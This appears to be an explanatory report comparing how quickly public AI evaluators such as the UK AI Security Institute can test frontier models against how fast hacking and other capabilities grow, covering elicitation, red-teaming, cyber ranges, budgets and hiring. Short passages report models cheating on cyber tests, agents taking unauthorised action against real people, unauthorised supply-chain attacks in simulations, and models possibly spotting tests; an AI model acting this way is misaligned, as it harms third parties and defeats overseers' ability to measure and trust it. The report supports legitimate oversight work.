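# How fast public regulators can learn to evaluate frontier AI, compared with how fast AI advances

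## What a frontier evaluation involves and which public bodies do it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build many of the best-known ones and release new versions every few months. An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters that stop a model from helping with, say, a weapon or a break-in. The companies evaluate their own models, and since late 2023 governments have evaluated them too. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British testing institute as prime minister, explained that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, The Star, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times).

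That institute, the AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 that AI capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though this remained highly uncertain. Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary committee, and Byrne (2026) printed it in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Oversight covers more than testing, but a government that cannot measure a capability has little basis for the rest of its oversight.

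### One evaluation from start to finish

In one of AISI's tests, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The attack takes place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network used for testing. AISI described its method for such tests in its first year, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

Evaluators begin by choosing a risk and tracing how the harm would come about. For example, a network attacker might break into one machine, steal passwords, and move through other machines to reach the data they want. The evaluators ask which of those steps a model could help with. AISI's early priorities were chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on individuals and society, systems that act on their own in ways that limit human oversight, and the strength of safeguards. This work needs people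 who know the threats, such as microbiologists, hackers and intelligence officers. Governments have an advantage because their agencies hold secret information about real attackers. Ideally, evaluators also set a "capability threshold" in advance, meaning a result that should trigger action, but AISI had only begun to work on thresholds when it described its method.

Subject experts and software engineers have to work together to turn the risk into tasks. The simplest tasks are open questions. Another AI model marks the answers against an expert's rubric, and human experts score some of them to check its marking. To test agents, which are models with tools that let them act over many steps, AISI often hides a "flag" in a target computer system. A program can then score the agent on whether it finds the flag. When an ability is too dangerous to test directly, evaluators write a harmless substitute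 task and have to show that success on it predicts success at the real task.

Evaluators also have to choose a test's difficulty carefully. Once models solve nearly all of a test, it is saturated, and evaluators can no longer use it to compare them. Only a harder test fixes this. A test that no model can even begin is equally uninformative, which is why AISI recommends partial credit. Partial credit works well for a long attack. If one model completes nine of the 32 steps, for example, and its successor completes fifteen, evaluators have some warning before any model finishes.

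AISI tries to finish all this preparation, including a draft of the report, before its evaluators see the new model. Pre-deployment access, an outside evaluator's use of a model before its public release, often lasts only a short time. AISI asks for a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards and train the model further, and talks with the engineers who know it best. It also wants guarantees that the company will not log its test questions. In return, AISI has to protect a valuable trade secret, so it gives each company and each exercise a code name and shares information only with named staff. Negotiators and security engineers do much of the work at this stage.

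Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Evaluators reword the instructions, adjust the model's settings, train it on similar tasks, get round its refusals, and build software around it ("scaffolding") that lets it use files or the internet and query itself repeatedly. They also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write before they stop the run, and is therefore a measure of the computing power they use. If they stop a long attack too early, they will underestimate what the model can do.

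A public tester can underestimate a model without noticing, because poor elicitation and a weak model produce the same low score. AISI admitted in its first year that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit as much as a well-motivated attacker would. Tuning prompts on the same tasks used for scoring leads evaluators to overestimate the model, so they keep a separate set of tasks for each. The people who are good at elicitation are machine-learning engineers with long experience of similar models, and AI companies want to hire them too. Safeguards are tested by a "red team" of specialists who play the attacker. According to The Star, AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

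Evaluators need to run each test more than once, because a model's output varies from run to run and an attacker can try again. Suppose a model completes the whole attack one time in ten. The chance that *n* independent runs all fail is 0.9 to the power *n*, so a single run misses the ability 90% of the time and ten runs still miss it 35% of the time. It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Each run may use up a full token budget, so this step requires both statisticians and money for computing. Expert red-teaming takes human hours instead, and AISI usually tried each scenario only once.

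Someone then has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. A run may have failed because a tool crashed, or succeeded through a shortcut, such as opening a file where the task's author had left the answer. Recognising when a result doesn't reflect the model's real ability takes patience and knowledge of the field. AISI is also studying whether models recognise a test and change their behaviour, which would make even a clean transcript harder to trust.

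Evaluators compare a model's score with human performance to learn what the score means. This requires a separate experiment, in which they must decide how expert the people should be, how long they get, whether they may use the internet and how to motivate them to try hard. The 20 hours for the network attack is one such comparison. Timing people on many tasks allows a more general measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, such as 80%. Researchers express its growth as a doubling time, the time it takes to double, and the same measure can describe growth in staff numbers.

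An uplift study goes further and compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. AISI calls such studies time-consuming and impractical for every risk. Official guidance on them is recent: the US standards institute, NIST, published a first draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until February. ("SI" is the US government's current abbreviation for what most people call AI.)

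Finally, the evaluators must report to a minister or a company what the result implies and how far to trust it. AISI aims to get its findings to the developer before release. It publishes some and shares others only with certain agencies and companies. The whole sequence takes longer the deeper the evaluation goes, and AISI planned three levels of depth. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and writing. If they show a worrying jump, evaluators follow up with one to two weeks of elicitation by hand and some expert probing. Full red-teaming and uplift studies take several weeks. AISI left open how often a quick test misses something that a slower one would have caught, and after such a miss the slower test might never start.

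Even the deepest level does not certify that a system is safe. AISI considered the science too new for that and described an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses.

### The public bodies and their powers

Britain and the United States have given this work to research and standards bodies, the European Union to supervisors with a law behind them.

| Body | Earlier names | Part in evaluation | Can it compel access? |
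| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI (UK) | AI Safety Institute, until February 2025 | Tests frontier models before and after release | No; voluntary agreements |
| CAISSI (US) | US AI Safety Institute, until June 2025; then CAISI, until 2026 | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; assesses foreign models; drafts guidelines | No; voluntary agreements |
| AI Office (EU) | None | Supervises general-purpose AI models | Yes, since August 2026 |
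| Market surveillance authorities (EU member states) | None | Check AI systems on sale | Yes, within the EU's product rules |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | International Network of AI Safety Institutes, until December 2025 | Develops common methods | No |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. It tests leading AI systems, briefs policymakers and looks for technical remedies. It is not a regulator, as the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stressed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), and it has no statutory right to access models. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their reviews. Access resumed after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach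 Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Carvao (2025) read as a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the new name does not refer to a different kind of model. The federal government had by then replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts find more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

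CAISSI is part of NIST, which sets out the centre's mandate in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks. It also represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, so it has a duty to defend the companies whose models it tests. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, in a story carried by ABC News (2026) as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

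The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. *Article 92* of the Act (European Commission) allows the office to evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. The Act also requires every member state to designate a market surveillance authority (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), which checks whether products on sale, including AI systems, meet EU law. These national authorities deal mainly with finished systems, such as recruitment tools, while the AI Office deals mainly with the general-purpose models underlying them.

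The International Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator. Its first guidance for outside evaluators is voluntary for members. The guidance covers the choice of objectives, comparable scoring, elicitation and log-keeping, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

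### Company teams and independent evaluators

Evaluation teams inside AI companies do much the same work with better access to the models. They can test a model during training, they know what went into it, and they can switch off its safeguards without anyone's permission. The company uses their results when making decisions about release and publishes some of them in a "system card" alongside the model. The Star reports that AISI, by contrast, receives no information about how the leading companies train their models.

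Some evaluators are independent of both AI companies and the state. METR, an American non-profit, is best known for measuring time horizons on software tasks. Apollo Research, which started in London, tests whether models deceive the people who use or supervise them, for example by hiding what they are doing or failing a test on purpose. Such groups need the developer's consent to test unreleased models, and sometimes to publish what they find. In an exchange he published, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

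### Three meanings of lag

Lag is the time between when a developer's model gains a capability and when a public body can measure and report on it. People who say that public evaluation "lags" may mean this delay, that the tests are weak, or that nobody acts on the findings. Later sections measure all three.

In April 2026 AISI released its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, six days after the company announced it. The real lag was longer, because Anthropic had the model before the announcement.

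An evaluation can also finish on time but understate what a model can do. A public body may elicit less of a model's capability than the developer's own team does if it has a smaller token budget or cannot switch off the safeguards. A gap between their scores on the same model would be evidence of this. Testing quickly makes the problem worse because the quickest tests are the shallowest. But the developer's tests are not always stronger, as AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

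Even a prompt and thorough evaluation may change nothing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments differ. It listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment among the gaps in British law. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change it. In AISI's case, the company still decides whether to release a model, and more staff or faster computers would not change that.

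## How fast AI capabilities grow and how quickly tests wear out

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task an AI model could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a factor of about 5.9 per year. This is probably the most useful single figure for the speed a public evaluator has to match, because a government body produced it with its own tests of leading models. The estimate is uncertain, and two models that AISI tested that spring far exceeded the trend.

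### How researchers fit a time horizon

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a "narrow cyber suite" of self-contained hacking problems, including reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and breaking into websites. To estimate how long a human expert would need for each problem, AISI timed experts on over a third of them and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It then runs each model on the whole suite and records how often the model succeeds.

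Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so evaluators can fit a curve to the success rates. The method comes from METR and uses a logistic curve:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on half-hour tasks and a 20% chance on eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

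AISI focuses on how long a task can be, measured by the time an expert needs, for a model to succeed 80% of the time. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in the test suite, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per task.

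The last step is to plot the horizons of the best models by date and fit an exponential curve to them. If the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year.

AISI's previous estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling every eight months. The estimates may differ partly because they cover different periods. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 plotted cyber results from early 2023 and gave eight months as an upper bound. The newer estimate starts with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

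Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, provided one outside check by applying METR's method to hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI provided another by calculating a doubling time from METR's own results on software tasks.

| Estimate | Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
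| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's results, calculated by AISI | Software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The recent estimates agree fairly well, given how little data each uses. AISI's estimated doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months when it left out one model at a time. Including Anthropic's Mythos Preview in the METR calculation shortens the doubling time to four months, or eightfold growth in a year. In May, AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that by December AISI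 had raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year and saw no sign of a slowdown.

### What the horizon leaves out

A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours, because AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. AISI's suite covers only some of the skills a real attack needs. AISI has since found that raising the token limit changes how fast the frontier appears to move. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may not reflect the skill the task was meant to test.

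Work that calls for judgement is harder to score, and models are worse at it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR updated its software measure on 20 November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This suggests that public bodies still need people to invent their tests.

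Critics say benchmark growth exaggerates progress on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with those OpenAI and Google found for real work at their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had tried six models on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

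These are good reasons not to treat a doubling time as a forecast of economic or criminal impact. They matter less for whether evaluators can keep up, because evaluators need to replace tests as fast as models master them, even if office work changes more slowly.

### How a suite of tests runs out

By May 2026, AISI's narrow suite had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to test frontier models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the 2.5 million token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted the limit.

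Fitting the logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model solves every task, an h of 20 hours fits the results about as well as an h of 200, so the results set no upper bound on the estimate. This is why AISI's figures for the two models have such wide margins of error. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. It therefore keeps the limit to keep comparing the models, even though it knows the limit understates their abilities.

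This speed surprised even people who expected growth. With time horizons doubling every 4.7 months, it would take about 23 months to get from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours. AISI reported perfect scores on eight-hour tasks about eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release. The comparison is rough, because the sample was only six tasks and a perfect score on them is not a fitted horizon.

Evaluators can extend a test suite's useful life by adding longer tasks, but by less than one might expect. If they make the hardest tasks k times as long, the suite lasts another d × log2(k) months, where d is the doubling time in months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, tasks twice as long add 4.7 months, and tasks ten times as long add just under 16. The cost of timing human experts, however, rises in proportion to task length. Timing three experts takes 36 hours of paid work for a 12-hour task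 and 360 hours for a 120-hour task. AISI already has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks.

Another remedy is to rebuild tests with new material. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The drop shows that new material can make a test useful again. It doesn't show how much of the original score came from skill and how much from flaws that were in the model's training data. Evaluators also have to rebuild such a test every few months.

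### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

AISI took its first hacking tasks from public "capture the flag" puzzles. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute was moving on because the puzzles were unrealistic, too simple for advanced systems, and poor at representing the monitoring that real defenders do. AISI wanted cyber ranges with several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. The security company SpecterOps designed and built its first ranges, as AISI acknowledges in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

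Between late February and late March 2026, AISI published results for seven models on two of these ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The Last Ones is the 32-step corporate attack that takes a skilled person about 20 hours. It simulates a small, weakly defended network with a route in that the designers planted. Within about two months of publication, a model had completed The Last Ones, and by May a model had completed both ranges.

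AISI had meanwhile begun building harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a test of whether models can find and exploit a way into a network when the designers have not planted one. The designers had worked through the likely attacks in advance (threat modelling), and experts had reviewed the network's security.

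Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to hold "a lot longer".

| Model | Range | Full completions | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None; 16 of 32 steps on average | April 2026 |
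| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10; 22 steps on average | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 at first, later 3 of 10 | By May 2026 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | December 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | December 2026 |
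| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

The step counts for Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview come from Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, and GPT-5.5's first result comes from gentic.news. These counts show that partial credit is useful, because models got further into the attack before any of them finished it, and then finished it more often. AISI had no such warning on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt and the next models in the comparison succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, in which case the jump was smaller than it looks.

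Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. According to Thesis9, a setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching or responding. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks, so there was less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI ran the test with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, so the public would not get the same results from the released model.

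Even so, the result is hard to dismiss, because the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

Nobody knows how long a human team would take to break into Zero Energy. AISI considers it significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot put a precise number on the difference, so it cannot place Zero Energy on the time-horizon scale. Some press coverage compared the best run, 5 hours 18 minutes, with the five months spent building the range, but build time doesn't measure how long a human team would need to break in.

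A saturated range can still show differences in how much time and money models need to solve it. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI plans a new version with two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. In May, it said it was adding active defenders to its ranges, which would test whether a model can avoid detection.

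Five months is slightly longer than one doubling time. If the 4.7-month trend continues, the models available when designers start building a range will have about half the horizon of those tested on it when it opens. The designers therefore have to make the range much harder than any model they can try it on could handle, but not so hard that every later model fails too. Real software is another source of test material. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's makers, that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified. Some were in widely used software and mobile systems.

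### Chemistry, biology and autonomy

AISI publishes figures less often for areas outside hacking. Its most complete account is still the Trends Report of December 2025, which draws on tests of more than 30 models. People with relevant PhDs scored 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. Models passed the biologists' score in early 2024, and by 2025 the best exceeded it by about 60%, which implies a score of roughly 61%. Models can still improve on the biology test, but the expert baseline no longer distinguishes one new model from another.

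Models also got better at helping with practical laboratory work. AISI found that they first wrote workable instructions for experiments in late 2024, and that by 2025 they were up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting experiments. Non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group who had only the internet. But models still struggled to design plasmids, small circles of DNA, from beginning to end, and might join the sequences in the wrong order. By October 2026 the institute was studying a harder question, whether coding agents can re-create specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will provide less protection.

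In late 2023, models autonomously completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person an hour. By mid-2025, they completed over 40%. Their success rate on simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. At that point, AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate without being prompted.

Later results cover models' behaviour as well as their capabilities. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks target software that other programs rely on. In its summary of 9 November, METR (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step" above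 Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but it was unsure.

### Release dates and the open-weight deadline

Developers release new models faster than evaluators build new ranges. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, AISI was publishing results on GPT-6 Astra by 28 September, and OpenAI issued the system card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. These three models appeared within about four months, less time than AISI needed to build Zero Energy. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 eight days before GPT-6.2's system card, so evaluators who cover both companies had two leading models to deal with in the same fortnight.

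The number of model releases understates how much testing evaluators have to do, because developers keep training a model after evaluators first see it. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones twice as often as the version it had tested earlier. An evaluator who tests each named model only once can miss a change that large.

Open-weight models set a firmer deadline. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run the model. AISI found in July 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Also in July 2026, AISI and CAISSI, then called CAISI, jointly found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American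 closed models in hacking ability.

While a dangerous ability exists only in closed models, the companies running them can refuse requests, watch for misuse, suspend accounts and limit access to approved users. They can do none of this once a comparable model is on thousands of private computers. Users can train away its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. Removing dangerous material from the training data before training may help, but AISI examined this approach in open-weight protein models and found that the protection might not survive further training. Public evaluators are therefore most useful in the months between the release of a closed model and its open equivalent, when a warning still gives software makers and network owners time to fix weaknesses.

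If the gap of four to seven months applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, an open-weight model of similar hacking ability would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. AISI reported the Zero Energy result two weeks after OpenAI published the model's system card, so defenders would still have most of the gap left. If AISI had needed to build the range first, the five months of construction would have used up all of a four-month gap and most of a seven-month one.

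The gap is an estimate from a few models, and saturated tests make it hard to measure. It may widen again if open developers lack computing power or hold back their strongest systems. Attackers are already using open models, though these still trail the leading systems. In November the NCSC attributed part of a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency added that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, which organisations could fix without waiting for the next evaluation.

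## Budgets, hiring and pay in Britain, the United States and the laboratories

A public body needs more people to replace ranges like Zero Energy faster, and governments have hired slowly. AISI's technical staff has doubled about every 13 months since May 2024, while the length of hacking tasks that models can complete has doubled every 4.7 months. The American centre, CAISI, had about a sixth of AISI's funding and less than a third of its staff in 2026, and it lost two directors that year.

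### Public money

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI belonged to until July 2026, allocated it £66 million for the financial year 2025–26. In its annual report and accounts, DSIT (2026) reported a total of £240 million for the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. That averages £60 million a year, slightly less than the 2025–26 allocation even before inflation. The government was therefore planning to keep AISI's budget roughly level over a period in which task lengths would double about ten times on the current trend.

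Both sums are plans and may differ from what AISI actually spent. DSIT's AI group, for example, underspent its capital budget by £21.3 million in 2025–26 because of a supercomputer project. DSIT's breakdown of its main areas of spending has no separate line for the institute, whose budget is tiny compared with the £9.7 billion that went to UKRI, the national research funder.

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) included an additional £120 million for AISI, with no period specified. Spread over the same four years, the money would raise AISI's average budget to £90 million a year. If it starts in 2027–28 and runs for three years, AISI would have about £100 million a year over that period. Either way, the increase on 2025–26 is between a third and a half, which is substantial for a public body but well short of a doubling.

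CAISI's budget for the 2026 fiscal year is given as either $10 million or $15 million, depending on whether a loan is counted. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for that year. The centre also received a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, adds half of the loan to the appropriation to get about $15 million, while ABC News gives only the $10 million. The lower figure is the better guide to what the centre can count on, because the loan covered only those two years, which ended on 30 September 2026. IFP also points out that officials granted the loan for a narrower purpose than the centre's current duties.

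The same difference explains why two comparisons with Britain seem to conflict. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The pound was worth about $1.34 in October, based on a conversion in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At that rate, £60 million is $80 million, or eight times $10 million, and £66 million is $89 million, or just under six times $15 million.

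Other governments have committed much less than Britain. Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute in 2024. Australia announced A$29.9 million in late 2025, and its institute was still recruiting when AAP's *AI on a budget* compared it with its foreign peers. Singapore designated an existing university centre as its institute. That centre had opened in 2022 with S$50 million for research on digital trust in general. Japan and South Korea placed their institutes inside larger state technology agencies, so their budgets are hard to separate out and compare with AISI's.

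| Body | Money | Period or date | Technical staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI (UK) | £66 million allocated | 2025–26 | More than 30 in May 2024; more than 100 in the 2025–26 accounts |
| AISI (UK) | £240 million planned | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | No published target |
| AISI (UK) | £120 million extra | Announced October 2026; no period given | No published target |
| CAISSI (US) | $10 million appropriated, plus about $5 million of a loan | Fiscal year 2026 | No official figure; under a third of AISI's staff in July 2026 |
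| CAISSI (US) | $27 million requested | Fiscal year 2027 | No official figure |
| Canada | C$50 million | Five years, announced 2024 | No comparable figure |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | Announced late 2025 | Recruiting |
| Singapore | S$50 million for the whole host centre | From 2022 | No comparable figure |

### How fast AISI's staff has grown

AISI reported just over 30 technical staff in May 2024. DSIT's permanent secretary, the department's senior official, wrote in its accounts for the year to 31 March 2026 that the institute had grown to over 100. He signed the accounts on 3 July.

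Growing from 30 to 100 staff takes log2(100/30), or 1.74, doublings. If AISI passed 100 at the end of March 2026, the growth took a little over 22 months, so the doubling time was about 13 months. Using the date of the July signature instead raises the doubling time to nearly 15 months, while assuming AISI had already reached 100 by the end of 2025 lowers it to about 11. Both headcounts are also rounded minimums ("over 30", "over 100"), so 13 months is only a rough estimate.

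A 13-month doubling time means about 1.9-fold growth a year. That is fast for a government body, but far slower than the 5.9-fold annual growth for hacking tasks.

The same team can run a longer test if it has good software and enough computing power, so an evaluator doesn't need staff in proportion to the time horizon. But some of the work does grow with the length of the tasks, most clearly timing human experts and probably also reading the transcripts of long runs. AISI also had more companies, more versions of each model and more kinds of risk to cover in 2026 than in 2024.

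AISI's budget makes it unlikely that its staff can keep growing even at the 2024–26 rate. The £66 million for 2025–26 comes to about £660,000 for each of 100 technical employees, which also has to cover other staff, computing, grants and contracts. At the same ratio, £90 million a year would support 136 technical staff and £100 million about 150. Another doubling on the 13-month schedule would bring the technical staff to 200 by about May 2027. To reach that number, AISI would have to spend much less per technical employee, perhaps by making fewer grants or automating more of its testing.

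CAISI doesn't publish its headcount, but two rough calculations give similar answers. If Transformer's ratio holds for technical staff, CAISI has about 30 of them. IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 all-in. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and $15 million for 43, with nothing left for computing or contractors. So CAISI could hardly have afforded many more people in 2026, however well it recruited.

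### Hiring without open competition

British civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition, a process that suited AISI badly. In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, that it was competing with companies for the people it wanted. Those candidates expected to start work about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

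Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act already let the commission exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the civil service justified it. AISI argued that it had to set up a team quickly for an urgent goal and that the skills it needed did not exist elsewhere in government. But an ordinary exemption at senior level needs approval for each appointment, which would have used up much of the time saved.

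The commission and AISI therefore piloted "class approvals", in which the commission approves a type of job and the way AISI will fill it before anyone knows who will be appointed. AISI can then appoint people within those limits without seeking permission each time. A "bulk approval", by contrast, covers a list of named people. Candidates still face several technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI reports its appointments to the commission, which publishes the most senior ones. The pilot began with a small number of posts. The commission raised the allowance after AISI improved its reporting, and has since extended the method to other organisations.

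The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists 33 appointments reported between April and October 2025, 15 of them made by AISI. Pay Band 2 is the level of a civil service director, who normally runs a large area of policy or operations. Some of AISI's recruits had management titles, such as head of testing, head of alignment and chief information security officer. Others were research engineers, software engineers and scientists. The commission counts a job in the band if either its grade or its salary reaches that level, so AISI could pay a specialist like a director without giving them a department to run.

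All 15 appointments were for 24 months. (The other 18 people on the list were on secondment, and none worked for AISI.) A fixed term makes it easier to justify skipping open competition, and it may appeal to researchers who want a couple of years in government before returning to a company or university. The head of testing's term and several others end in spring 2027. If 100 technical staff were all on two-year terms and none stayed on, AISI would have to hire 50 people a year to stay the same size. The true number is lower because some staff are permanent and some terms will be renewed, but AISI has not published the proportions.

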